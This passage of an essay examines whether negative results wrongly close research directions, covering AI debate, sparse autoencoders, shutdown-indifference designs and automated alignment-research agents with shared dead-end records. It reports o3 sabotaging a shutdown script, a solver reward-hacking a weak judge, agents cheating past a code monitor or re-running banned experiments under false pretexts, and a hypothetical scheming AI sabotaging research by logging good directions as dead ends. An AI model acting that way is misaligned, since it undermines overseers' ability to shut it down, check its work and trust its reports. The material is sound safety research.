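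The drug companies that Krieger studied responded most strongly, more than doubling the rate at which they dropped projects after a very similar drug failed. Continuing a project costs a company millions, so it has a strong reason to pay attention to such failures. Nobody knows whether the dropped drugs would have worked, so we can't tell from the study whether the companies overreacted.

People seem to respond more strongly to a negative result when they have more to lose. Someone who merely cites a study loses little if it fails to replicate, a retraction may damage the reputations of people who work on related topics, and after a failed trial a company has reason to think it may lose its own money. The ALPAC report had a much larger effect than any of these averages, partly because its readers included the officials who controlled the budgets.

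Averages can also hide rare closures of that size. A 5% fall in citations could mean that every neighbouring topic lost 5% of its citations, or that one topic in twenty lost nearly all of them while the rest were unaffected. An even fall would rarely close a line of work, but a concentrated one would close several. To tell them apart, a study would have to report how many topics collapsed as well as the average change.

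## Negative results in alignment research and what followed them

Averages over thousands of papers are a poor guide to a field as small as alignment, where one team's change of plan can remove much of the effort behind an idea. Three alignment approaches have had well-known negative results since 2015: debate between AI systems, sparse autoencoders, and agents that do not mind being switched off. So far, none is a clear case of premature closure. Work on debate and shutdown continued, and it is too early to tell for sparse autoencoders.

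### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do by having two systems debate an answer and a person judge who won. For example, if one system submits a large change to a program, its opponent might claim that one function returns a wrong value, then narrow the dispute to a single call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge with limited time could settle problems far too large to check directly, assuming the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

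*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments in which people played all the parts, debating physics questions before judges who knew little physics. Changes to the rules countered most of the dishonest debaters' tricks. For example, when a debater kept shifting the meaning of a word, the new rules let the opponent question a stand-in who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But even under the new rules, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

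In an example from formal logic, a debater defends a false claim F by choosing a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserting both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but a debater who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which. The debater defending F can then split each of the two claims in the same way, using a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

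Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. If she checks 100, the chance is 10%, and she needs to check 950 to reach 95%. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that there is an error somewhere and that any given step is 99.9% likely to be fine. A dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument of 1,000 steps. In both cases, a judge who checks one step will almost always find it sound.

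The difficulty depends on how few errors it takes to ruin the argument. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, checking 30 steps at random will expose a failed argument about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano wrote that a judge could still trust an argument short enough, or robust enough, for a random search to expose its flaws. But they believed that many important decisions have no such argument, and called the problem a possible "important quantitative limitation" for debate. They had no fix and were already considering other methods, such as ways of trusting what a model learns from data.

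### Protocols that avoid the problem

Irving later returned to the problem with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their method, the debaters write out the whole argument so that an opponent can point to a bad step. The human judge then needs to make only a fixed number of judgements, however long the argument is. But the debater must be able to write out everything in a form that people can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, explains that this is restrictive because an AI system's own route to an answer may be short while the version that people can check is too long to produce.

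The three then designed *prover-estimator debate*, which keeps the narrowing-down and removes the opponent's duty to find the flaw. The protocol is set out by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. For the argument with one false step in 1,000, it could go as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into ten subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them. He may say that one of the ten is false and that he has no idea which, so each is 90% likely to be true.
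3. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, and divides it into ten more. Bob now puts each of these at 99%.
4. In the last round they reach single steps, each of which Bob puts at 99.9%. A person checks the one that Alice picked.

If Alice says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 when the step is true and loses 0.999 when it is false, so her average gain is 0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0. She also gets a starting reward for agreeing with Bob's first estimate of the whole claim, but Bob has called the claim false. She therefore earns nothing from the flaw, even though nobody has found it.

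Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works against any dishonest prover, on average over the questions. Bob always has a strategy that produces probabilities Alice cannot tell from the truth, and it needs only modestly more computation than hers if each claim is divided into few parts. Their bound includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for the ten in the illustration. The proof shows that a good strategy exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the strategy.

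An honest Alice may earn very little for a correct argument, because Bob can assign 99.9% to every step while insisting that one of them is false. Alice is right that each figure is too low, but she gains only 0.001 for pointing this out. To guarantee her a worthwhile reward, the protocol assumes *stability*, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the main claim. If each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the main claim's probability can be off by at most ρ × ε.

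A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because ten small errors can add up. A claim that survives unless at least five of the ten fail has ρ = 2. The number of debates that training needs to produce a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. Over three rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for the first claim and 8 for the second. So when every step must hold, the protocol is no better than checking steps at random.

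The protocol stops obfuscated arguments from winning, but it also rejects a true answer if the honest prover cannot find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. They suggest leaving mathematical proofs, in which every step matters, to proof-checking software, and using debate where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion. Barnes and Christiano had allowed nearly the same exception in 2020.

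The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are co-authors on the version dated July 2026.

### Debate in training

Until recently, most experiments on debate had already trained models argue and measured whether the judge did better. The original proposal was to use debate during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested this on a Google model that solved competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging the solutions and supplying the reward. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there.

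| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critique recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, but only when it was limited to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a critic that used capital letters and demanded that the judge find a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They plan to continue the work on tasks without clear right answers.

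This experiment does not test the problem raised in 2020, because the solutions were short and a single critique replaced the repeated narrowing-down in which a flaw can hide. Guan and Hou (2026) came closer to testing it in *When Debate Fails*, where they trained agents in prover-estimator games. The agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information, so training did not produce the behaviour that the theorem rewards.

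The evidence about judges is also mixed. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for its answer unopposed. Debate did better when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested only whether debate gives the judge a more accurate signal on questions with checkable answers, and did not address obfuscated arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reported the difference its title describes. If that result holds up, it is a problem for plans to use weaker models as judges.

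Debate was an active direction in 2020, so it passes the first test for premature closure, but it fails the third because overall effort did not fall. Christiano left OpenAI soon after the negative result to study how to make a model report what it knows, and Barnes went on to found METR, which measures what AI systems can do. But groups at New York University, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute took debate up, and obfuscated arguments became one of its main research problems. The negative result attracted work because it showed exactly what was missing. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which proposes a method with one prover and no opponent, notes that recent work has concentrated on limitations such as obfuscated arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) added another protocol in October.

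### Sparse autoencoders and the simple baseline

A language model represents each word it processes as a list of a few thousand numbers, called *activations*. A single number rarely stands for just one concept, apparently because the model stores many more concepts than it has numbers, so the concepts overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network designed to separate these concepts.

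1. It converts the activations into strengths for a much larger set of *features*, often tens of thousands or more.
2. It rebuilds the original activations by adding up the features, each in proportion to its strength.
3. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and also penalises having many features active at once, so only a few dozen respond to any given word.

Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned that feature up, the model claimed to be the bridge. Alignment researchers hoped to find features for deception or hidden goals in the same way.

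In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, including Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, published negative results from a practical task: detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. The baseline was a *linear probe*, which works like a response unit in Rosenblatt's perceptron but takes a language model's activations as input.

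The probe on the model's original activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. A classifier using about twenty features could fit them and did well on similar requests, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A probe on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse than the probe on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

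Two other studies from early 2025 had similar results. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 data sets, including cases with few or mislabelled examples, where features might be expected to help. AxBench, a Stanford test, measured how well various methods detect a named concept and *steer* a model towards it, which means making its answers express the concept.

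| Task | Simple method | Its score | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 classification data sets | Ordinary classifiers | – | No consistent gain from adding it |
| AxBench, detecting a concept (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| AxBench, steering (0 to 2) | Asking the model in the prompt | 0.89 | 0.17 |

The DeepMind team announced that it would put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders. It said the method had helped find faults in data sets but would probably not transform interpretability, and that the field had invested too much in it.

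Critics of this conclusion did not dispute the measurements. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued in June 2025 that sparse autoencoders are for discovering unknown concepts, while the failed tasks concerned concepts the researchers could already name. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers cannot train one to find a problem they have not thought of. An Anthropic exercise published in the same month as the DeepMind results gives this argument some support. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other tools, but they could also search the training data, which probably made the task much easier.

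Others thought the features used in AxBench were a poor choice. Dana Arad and colleagues found that many features respond to a concept without influencing what the model writes. When they left those features out, steering worked two to three times better and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, and the team gave its own negative results and the parallel studies as the reason. Historians of the perceptron have no such statement from a funder. Work continued elsewhere. In June 2025, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to study why models that learn one narrow bad habit sometimes misbehave in general. That September, Anthropic used features to examine whether a new Claude model could tell when it was being tested. DeepMind also released a large new set of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025.

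In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* added to the doubts. It reported a test on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. On real models, versions with partly random components scored almost as well as properly trained ones on the usual measures. Good scores on those measures are therefore weak evidence that the method has found what a model computes.

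Research on sparse autoencoders meets two of the four tests, since it was very active in 2025 and one leading team cut its effort because of a limitation result. It is less clear that readers stretched the result, because the team stated its scope with unusual care. The last test cannot be decided yet. Nobody has shown that sparse autoencoders generally beat probes at detecting concepts with plenty of labelled examples, and if they never become the best tool for anything important, the team's decision will have been right. Rajamanoharan, who had developed some of the best-known autoencoder designs, also co-authored the August 2026 debate experiment with Kenton. This is only one case, but it illustrates how a closure at one laboratory can free people for another direction.

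### Making a system indifferent to shutdown

An AI system that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked in *Corrigibility* whether a designer could choose the system's goals so that it accepts a shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, build the same behaviour into any machines it creates, and otherwise do its job.

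The obvious design uses one measure of value while the button is untouched and another, which rewards shutting down, once someone presses it. Suppose a system that runs a factory expects a value of 100 if it carries on and 10 if it shuts down. It loses 90 when someone presses the button, so it has a reason to disconnect it. If shutting down were worth 200, it would try to get the button pressed. Armstrong's remedy, *utility indifference*, adds a compensation to the value of shutting down:

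compensation = expected value if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down if someone does

Here the compensation is 90, so the system expects 100 either way and gains nothing by interfering with the button.

But the system now behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, because a press makes no difference to its total. Suppose it builds a helper machine, and fitting the helper with a receiver for the shutdown signal would lower the expected value from 100 to 99. The receiver has no offsetting benefit, so the system leaves it out. Pressing the button still stops the factory, but the helper keeps running.

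The formula also has a loophole because it measures the value "if nobody presses". Suppose the factory's project is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50, for an average of 100. If the system can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the project goes badly, every case in which nobody presses is worth 150. The system would give up almost 50 to make this arrangement, although it would not improve the project. A designer can close the loophole by calculating the compensation from what would happen if someone forced the button to stay unpressed, but this does not give the system a reason to fit the receiver.

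Soares and his colleagues examined several such designs and found none that met all their requirements. They concluded that the problem was "wide-open". They had not proved it unsolvable, and they wrote the paper largely to get others to work on it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, models a robot that is uncertain about what people want. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 12 or −10 to a person, and only the person knows which. A robot that acts without checking achieves 1 on average. A robot that lets the person switch it off achieves 12 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 6, so it prefers to leave the switch alone. This advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain or if the person judges badly. Ryan Carey later showed that a robot with mistaken assumptions about people can have reason to ignore their shutdown commands.

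In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley generalised the difficulty by proving that, under conditions that look harmless, an agent that cares enough about outcomes will usually try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. Thornley proposes dropping one of these conditions, that the agent can rank any two outcomes. His agent has preferences between two runs of the same length but none between a longer run and a shorter one, so it will not give anything up to postpone shutdown. To train such an agent, he and his colleagues reduce the reward for a run length each time the agent repeats it, which teaches it to choose lengths at random. The method worked for simple agents on a small grid. In 2025 Aran Nayebi proposed another way around the difficulty, which replaces the single measure of value with five ranked ones and puts deference to people above the task.

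Researchers can now test how working AI systems respond to shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before the series ended. o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. Language models do not have the explicit measures of value that the 2015 paper analysed, so these runs neither confirm nor contradict its results.

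The 2015 paper did not close off research on the shutdown problem. Only a handful of people worked on the problem that year, and many more have done so since. No one has shown that any of the newer designs meets all the original requirements in a capable system. However, some readers seem to have overstated the result. In its yearly review of technical AI safety for 2025, Arb Research labels many entries with the long-standing problems they address, and one label is "Corrigibility is anti-natural", which the 2015 paper did not establish.

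### What the yearly reviews show

Arb Research's third review, for 2025, treats debate, sparse coding and corrigibility as live directions. It has a separate entry for "pragmatic" interpretability, which applies simple tools such as probes to concrete safety problems without trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. The DeepMind team moved in that direction after its negative results. The reviewers also say they track work that did not succeed, but they spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. A direction can shrink substantially before such a review shows it, and the review will rarely include the reason.

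Where the reviews and other public records show that something stopped, a negative result is often not the main reason. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to align systems much smarter than people, and dissolved it in May 2024 after its two leaders left. The 2025 review notes that the team has no named successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, turned from technical research to policy and public communication in early 2024 because it had come to think that alignment research would not succeed in time. Years of disappointing results on many problems led to that judgement, so the 2015 paper can have contributed only a little to it.

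The best candidate for a closed research direction is *iterated amplification*, which Barnes and Christiano mentioned alongside debate. A person answers a hard question by dividing it among copies of a model, and the model then learns to imitate the combined answer. Repeating this should gradually produce a model that can answer questions no person could answer alone. Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments limited this method too, because a model might divide a question into parts it cannot answer, and nobody could tell a good division from a bad one without checking all of it.

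A reader later asked under their post whether this was the main reason interest in iterated amplification had fallen so far, and got no reply there. The 2025 review's section on using AI to supervise AI has an entry for debate but no separate one for iterated amplification. However, Christiano, the method's main advocate, had moved to other problems, and companies had found that simply training models on people's ratings of their answers worked well enough for the models of the time. Work on the method slowed after 2020, but the cause is uncertain, and nobody has made another serious attempt that would show whether dropping it was a mistake.

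## Whether recorded dead ends could close off directions for automated alignment researchers

Alignment has few researchers to retry dropped directions such as iterated amplification, but AI agents could retry many of them. An *automated alignment researcher* is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. To avoid repeating old failures, it needs a *dead-end record*, a written account of an approach that someone tried or analysed and judged not to work. If that judgement is wrong, the record could lead every later agent to reject a good idea.

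### Five agents and a shared forum

In August 2026 Anthropic published a detailed trial of such researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), deception and obeying harmful requests in disguise. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model and tackled one fault at a time:

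1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey. Each entry explains a method, when it should and should not help, and how to reproduce it.
2. Five agents then work on the fault in parallel. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before it has any results.
3. An AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent trains the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores the result on three to five tests.
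4. The score and the code go on a forum that all five agents can read. Each agent starts its next attempt in a fresh session, with a file of what it has already tried and how it scored.

A run lasted up to 48 hours and typically produced about 150 scored methods. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The forum and the files contain low scores as well as high ones, so they also record dead ends.

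### How a shared record could lock in a mistake

The American verdict on neural networks mattered less to Amari, Ivakhnenko and the European groups, who had their own training, funders and questions. Five copies of one model have the same training, read the same survey and see the same scores, so they are likely to draw the same conclusion from a discouraging result. In the earlier example, ten groups that each made their own three attempts almost never all dropped a good line of research. Ten copies that all give up because of one shared record will drop it as often as a single group would.

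Training makes a wrongly recorded dead end harder to correct. A language model learns from papers, reviews and online discussions, so it may rate an approach poorly before it opens any file. Whoever maintains a shared record can delete a wrong entry, but cannot easily remove a bias the model learned from many repetitions of the same claim. A new model may have the same bias if its developers train it on the same text.

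Automated researchers also act on a verdict faster than people can check it. When the five agents try 150 methods in 48 hours, each starts a new one roughly every hour and a half and consults the leaderboard each time. A mistaken verdict could therefore affect all five within a few hours. A person who spent an hour on each method would need nearly four working weeks to review them all.

Some systems already let an agent judge a whole research direction. *EvoScientist* (2026), a system of AI agents for scientific discovery, prompts an agent to read a research proposal and the report of its experiments, then decide whether to record the proposal as a "failed direction". The agent is also prompted to give reusable signs of failure, so the entry can contain more than a verdict. But a single report is weak evidence against a whole direction.

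*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memory, concludes that *EvoScientist* and a similar system are good at accumulating findings and using them to steer later work. But it calls them "untested at recovering when the accumulation is poisoned", that is, when an accepted finding turns out to be wrong.

### The cost of keeping no record

Leaving failures out of the record also has drawbacks. In the recorded interview *Why we should publish failures in AI research*, Minsky (2011) complained that people in his field publish experiments in which a machine learns something but hardly ever publish failed ones. His example was a team that tries to teach a machine to tell cats from dogs with 4,000 pictures and finds that it does little better than chance. He said a physicist can win a Nobel Prize for showing that an old theory is not quite right, but an AI researcher who publishes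 a failure might lose the company funding the work. He wanted more institutions that do not depend on quick payoffs.

His example also shows why the wording of a failure matters. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest learned to recognise several breeds of cat and dog from a training set 300 times as large. A 2011 report that neural networks cannot tell cats from dogs would have been wrong within two years, whereas a report that a particular machine had failed with 4,000 pictures would have stayed true and suggested that more pictures might help.

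Agents without a good record of past attempts repeat themselves. *Organon* (2026) describes an AI system that improves programs by having many workers edit earlier versions. On one task, each worker at first saw only the edits already tried on the version it had received, and five of ten attempts in one lineage repeated a single idea. The system then showed workers the edits tried on all of that version's ancestors. After four workers on related versions independently pursued the same idea, the system began checking for repeats across the whole run. Each change saved effort but made workers less likely to retry a rejected idea on a different version of the program.

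Agents can repeat a failed experiment even when their instructions warn against it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) describes twelve weeks in which AI agents worked on two parts of Amazon's book-recommendation system. In one part, the agents tried at least six times training a model for 100 passes through the data (epochs). It failed each time, although their instructions included the words "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test". The agents justified each repeat by claiming that the context had changed.

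Chandran and colleagues count these repeats as a fault, and here they were, since all of them failed. But an agent that ignores a mistaken ban, even for a bad reason, would expose the mistake. Current agents follow recorded bans less closely than the argument for lock-in assumes. This is a poor safeguard against lock-in, because the agents did not choose which bans to ignore based on how doubtful the bans were, and developers are working to make agents follow their records more closely.

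The risk also depends on how much each attempt costs. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. When an attempt takes half an hour on one processor, a field can afford to repeat many old failures. But one attempt in the larger of the two Amazon projects took 9 to 19 hours on several processors and cost about 760 times as much as one in the smaller project. Alignment researchers will often face the higher cost, because a method that fails on a small model may still work on a large one, and a cheap retest on the small model would not show that.

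### Narrowing in the Anthropic study

Chen and colleagues measured how varied their agents' ideas were by sorting every method proposed for each fault into one of seven to ten families and calculating the *entropy* of the recent choices. With eight families, entropy is 3 bits when the agents use all of them equally and 0 when every recent method belongs to one family. Over the ten runs, variety stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, while scores kept rising, and they found no correlation between variety and performance.

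The agents' methods were much less varied on some faults than the average suggests. For sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each fault. On two other faults, the agents switched to a different kind of training halfway through because it was scoring better. But they would have no such scores for a family of methods that none of them had tried.

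Starting the agents from different ideas had little lasting effect. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and 30 runs that each started from one of these ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In a separate experiment on disguised harmful requests, the team gave each of the five agents a different human idea. The variety of methods began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 when all five agents shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Later in the runs, variety was near 0.4 bits, the value when 92% of recent methods belong to one family and 8% to another.

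The human ideas also show how easily a good start can look like a dead end. On three of the seven faults the researchers addressed, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities too much to count. The researchers had no chance to adjust their ideas after seeing a result. The score is also the geometric mean of the tests, so a method that closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none on a third scores 0, while one that closes 10% on all three scores 10%. The evaluator returns the separate results as well, but an agent that looked only at the leaderboard would rank the first method among the failures.

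Chen and colleagues also pushed the agents toward less familiar methods. For two faults, sycophancy and power seeking, they allowed a method only if another AI model judged it surprising enough given the existing literature. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. On the training tests, the filtered runs did better than the ordinary ones on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking. In a separate audit, where an AI model put the trained model in invented situations, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The agents' usual search had therefore missed at least one method that was as good or better, although two runs cannot show how often this happens.

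The study also removed parts of the set-up one at a time, using sycophancy as the test case.

| Condition | Share of the gap closed after 150 methods |
|---|---|
| Full set-up | 23.3% |
| No forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet and no literature survey | 20.7% |
| No internet, but a survey written beforehand | 29.4% |

Taken at face value, the forum added about six points and the survey nearly nine. But each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs under the same condition differ by more than that. The agents also did best with only part of the set-up, which suggests that chance played a large part. Removing the forum also hides other agents' successes along with their failures, so even precise results could not isolate the effect of recording dead ends.

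Another experiment in the study shows how weak results could be mistaken for a dead end. Chen and colleagues limited one team to *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to copy example answers, but let it use almost any examples. The team proposed more methods than any other in the comparison, and its best closed 4.5% of the gap on sycophancy. Another team could add a single term to the training objective, which made the model match the probabilities that a reference copy of itself gave to each next word. Its best method closed 18.7%.

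A careful agent that had seen only the first result might have recorded that fine-tuning barely reduces sycophancy. More than 150 attempts would have supported that entry, but they all had the same restriction, just as Palmer's biopsies all used the same stain.

Nobody in the study planted a false dead end to see whether the agents would recover from it. An experimenter could test this affordably by telling ten teams that the method with the added term had failed, giving ten others a narrower version of the same claim, and giving ten no claim, then measuring how many teams found the method anyway and how long they took. At $4 an hour per agent, a team of five working for 48 hours costs $960, so all thirty runs would cost under $30,000, plus the price of the processors.

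### Work that nobody can score

The agents in the study could measure their progress because each fault already had tests. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates research by how people evaluate it. Some work is judged by whether a number improves. In what he calls normal science, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting, they must rely on "just thinking about it", and he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker there. Alignment includes all three kinds.

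Anyone with a processor can retest, in half an hour, a finding that a certain training method does not reduce sycophancy. No such test exists for the claim that no design could make a powerful system accept being switched off. Minsky and Papert's opinion of layered machines was also conceptual in 1969, because nobody had a training method to try. Mistaken conceptual dead ends could therefore last longest, and the Anthropic study provides little evidence about them. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

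Carlsmith hopes that automated researchers will start with work whose results can be measured, including work on better ways to evaluate research whose results can't. He also considers AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims and might sabotage research or withhold good ideas. Such a system could do either discreetly by recording a promising direction as a dead end. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but those agents were trying to raise their scores or get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. A monitor that looks for inflated results could easily miss a result that an agent deliberately made worse.

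### Experiments with failure notes

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) compares agents that have notes on earlier failures with agents that do not. After each failed attempt, a separate curator agent writes a short record, choosing from fixed lists. The curator must classify the failure as local, limited to certain conditions or general, and recommend retrying, changing the method, narrowing the claim or abandoning the route. Before the next attempt, the research agent must accept or reject each record and give a reason.

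Agents solved 31.6% of a set of scientific programming tasks at the first attempt, and fresh agents without notes solved the same share when they tried again. With one failure record, the share was 36.8%. The percentages fit a set of 38 tasks, which would make this a gain of two tasks. Three rounds of raw error messages raised the share to 44.7%, and a single record condensed from three failed rounds raised it to 47.4%.

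Wang also tested agents on three problems about a recently proposed pair of equations for interacting waves. The agents had a bank of 58 records from related problems, 43 of them about failures.

| Records available | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 |
| Successes only | 1 of 3 |
| Failures only | 3 of 3 |
| Both | 3 of 3 |

Notes on failures helped more than notes on successes, because a method that works for one set of equations often fails on a similar one, and the failure notes described where. On four problems about a different pair of equations, agents with the same bank solved two, and agents without it solved none. The samples are very small, but the results support Minsky's view that failures are worth writing down.

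The experiment also shows that such notes can strongly influence an agent. In the one case Wang traces in detail, the agent changed a single component, as a record recommended, and rejected two other routes because the bank ruled them out. It solved the problem in two rounds. If the bank had been wrong about those routes, the agent would have rejected them anyway. The reported experiments did not include deliberately false records.

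Wang's stated aim is for a project "to pay for a failed route only once". If a good line of research succeeds in 30% of attempts, as in the earlier example, a project that took this literally would drop 70% of its good lines after one failure. The curator can guard against this by recommending a retry.

### A record that includes conditions for reopening

Ren (2026), in *EULER*, describes a more elaborate record, which a team built for AI agents that work on unsolved mathematical conjectures. The agents often translate a conjecture into another area of mathematics that has a useful tool, solve the translated problem and carry the answer back. Six inexpensive tests look for faults in the translation before the agents spend much on it. When a translation fails, the system records:

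- which version of it failed;
- the class of objects to which the failure applies;
- the first test that settled the matter;
- a *witness*, which is a concrete example of the failure;
- a *reopening condition*, which is a stated change in assumptions, scale or method that would make the dead end worth trying again.

The system attaches a different reopening condition to each type of failure. These are some of them:

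| What went wrong | What would justify reopening |
|---|---|
| The translation needs an assumption that the original problem lacks | A proof of the assumption, or a narrower claim |
| The translation merges objects that the argument must keep apart | A new encoding that separates them |
| The new area of mathematics offers no new tool | A different mechanism |
| Software or hardware failed | Repairs, followed by the same attempt |
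| The budget ran out | More budget or new evidence |

The last two rows keep an accidental failure from being mistaken for a mathematical one. In one run of the smaller Amazon project, 11 of 30 attempts failed because the scoring program ran out of time, which was no evidence against the ideas.

One of Ren's examples shows the value of recording a failure narrowly. A 2025 conjecture concerned how long a sequence must be before some short selection of its items is certain to add up to zero. EULER encoded the possible selections so that a program could check them all, but the first encoding treated repeated items as one and failed its test. The record listed the merging of repeated items as the cause and did not reject encoding as a method. A second encoding numbered every position, and the program searched all 4,095 selections from a sequence of twelve items and found a counterexample. If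 the record had rejected encoding altogether, it could have prevented this refutation.

In every round, EULER also reserves one place each for a direct attack on the conjecture, a translation into a neighbouring area and a translation into a distant area. The other places go to whichever routes look most promising. The reserved places prevent the safer translations from using up the whole budget.

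Ren's experiments do not test the failed-route record by itself. The closest one interrupted the system three times and changed an assumption and a theorem. Agents without stored state repeated 29 runs, those with a stored graph of tasks repeated 13, and those that also had a graph of mathematical claims repeated 4. The task graph holds failures alongside actions, budgets and restart points, so the experiment cannot show how much of the saving came from the failure records. The experiments also did not test the system without the reserved places.

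EULER settled 13 of 120 conjectures. Ren examined the other 107 and found that for seven of them, the system had a useful translation that one of its tests had blocked. The tests were still worth having, because without them the system reached nine wrong conclusions instead of three.

EULER's rule for reopening routes would need changing for alignment. An agent cannot reopen a route merely by using a different AI model or rewording the idea, which would have stopped the Amazon agents from repeating a failed setting with a new justification. But alignment experiments study models themselves, and a method that fails on a model with two billion parameters may work on one a hundred times larger. The scope of a dead end should therefore include the size of the model tested, and a larger model should count as a reason to reopen it.

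### The 1969 passage as a dead-end record

Minsky and Papert's hedged remark that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile" had some of the features that the EULER record requires, and the line closed anyway. Set out in EULER's format, the passage has obvious gaps:

| Field | What the book offered on layered machines |
|---|---|
| Version and scope | Machines with many layers in general |
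| Decisive test | None |
| Witness | None, since the theorems covered perceptrons without trainable hidden layers |
| Reopening condition | A powerful convergence theorem |

A stricter format would have shown that the test and witness were missing, but the hedge did not bring back the money and staff that had already gone. Retellings also left out the hedge, even those by Minsky and Papert themselves.

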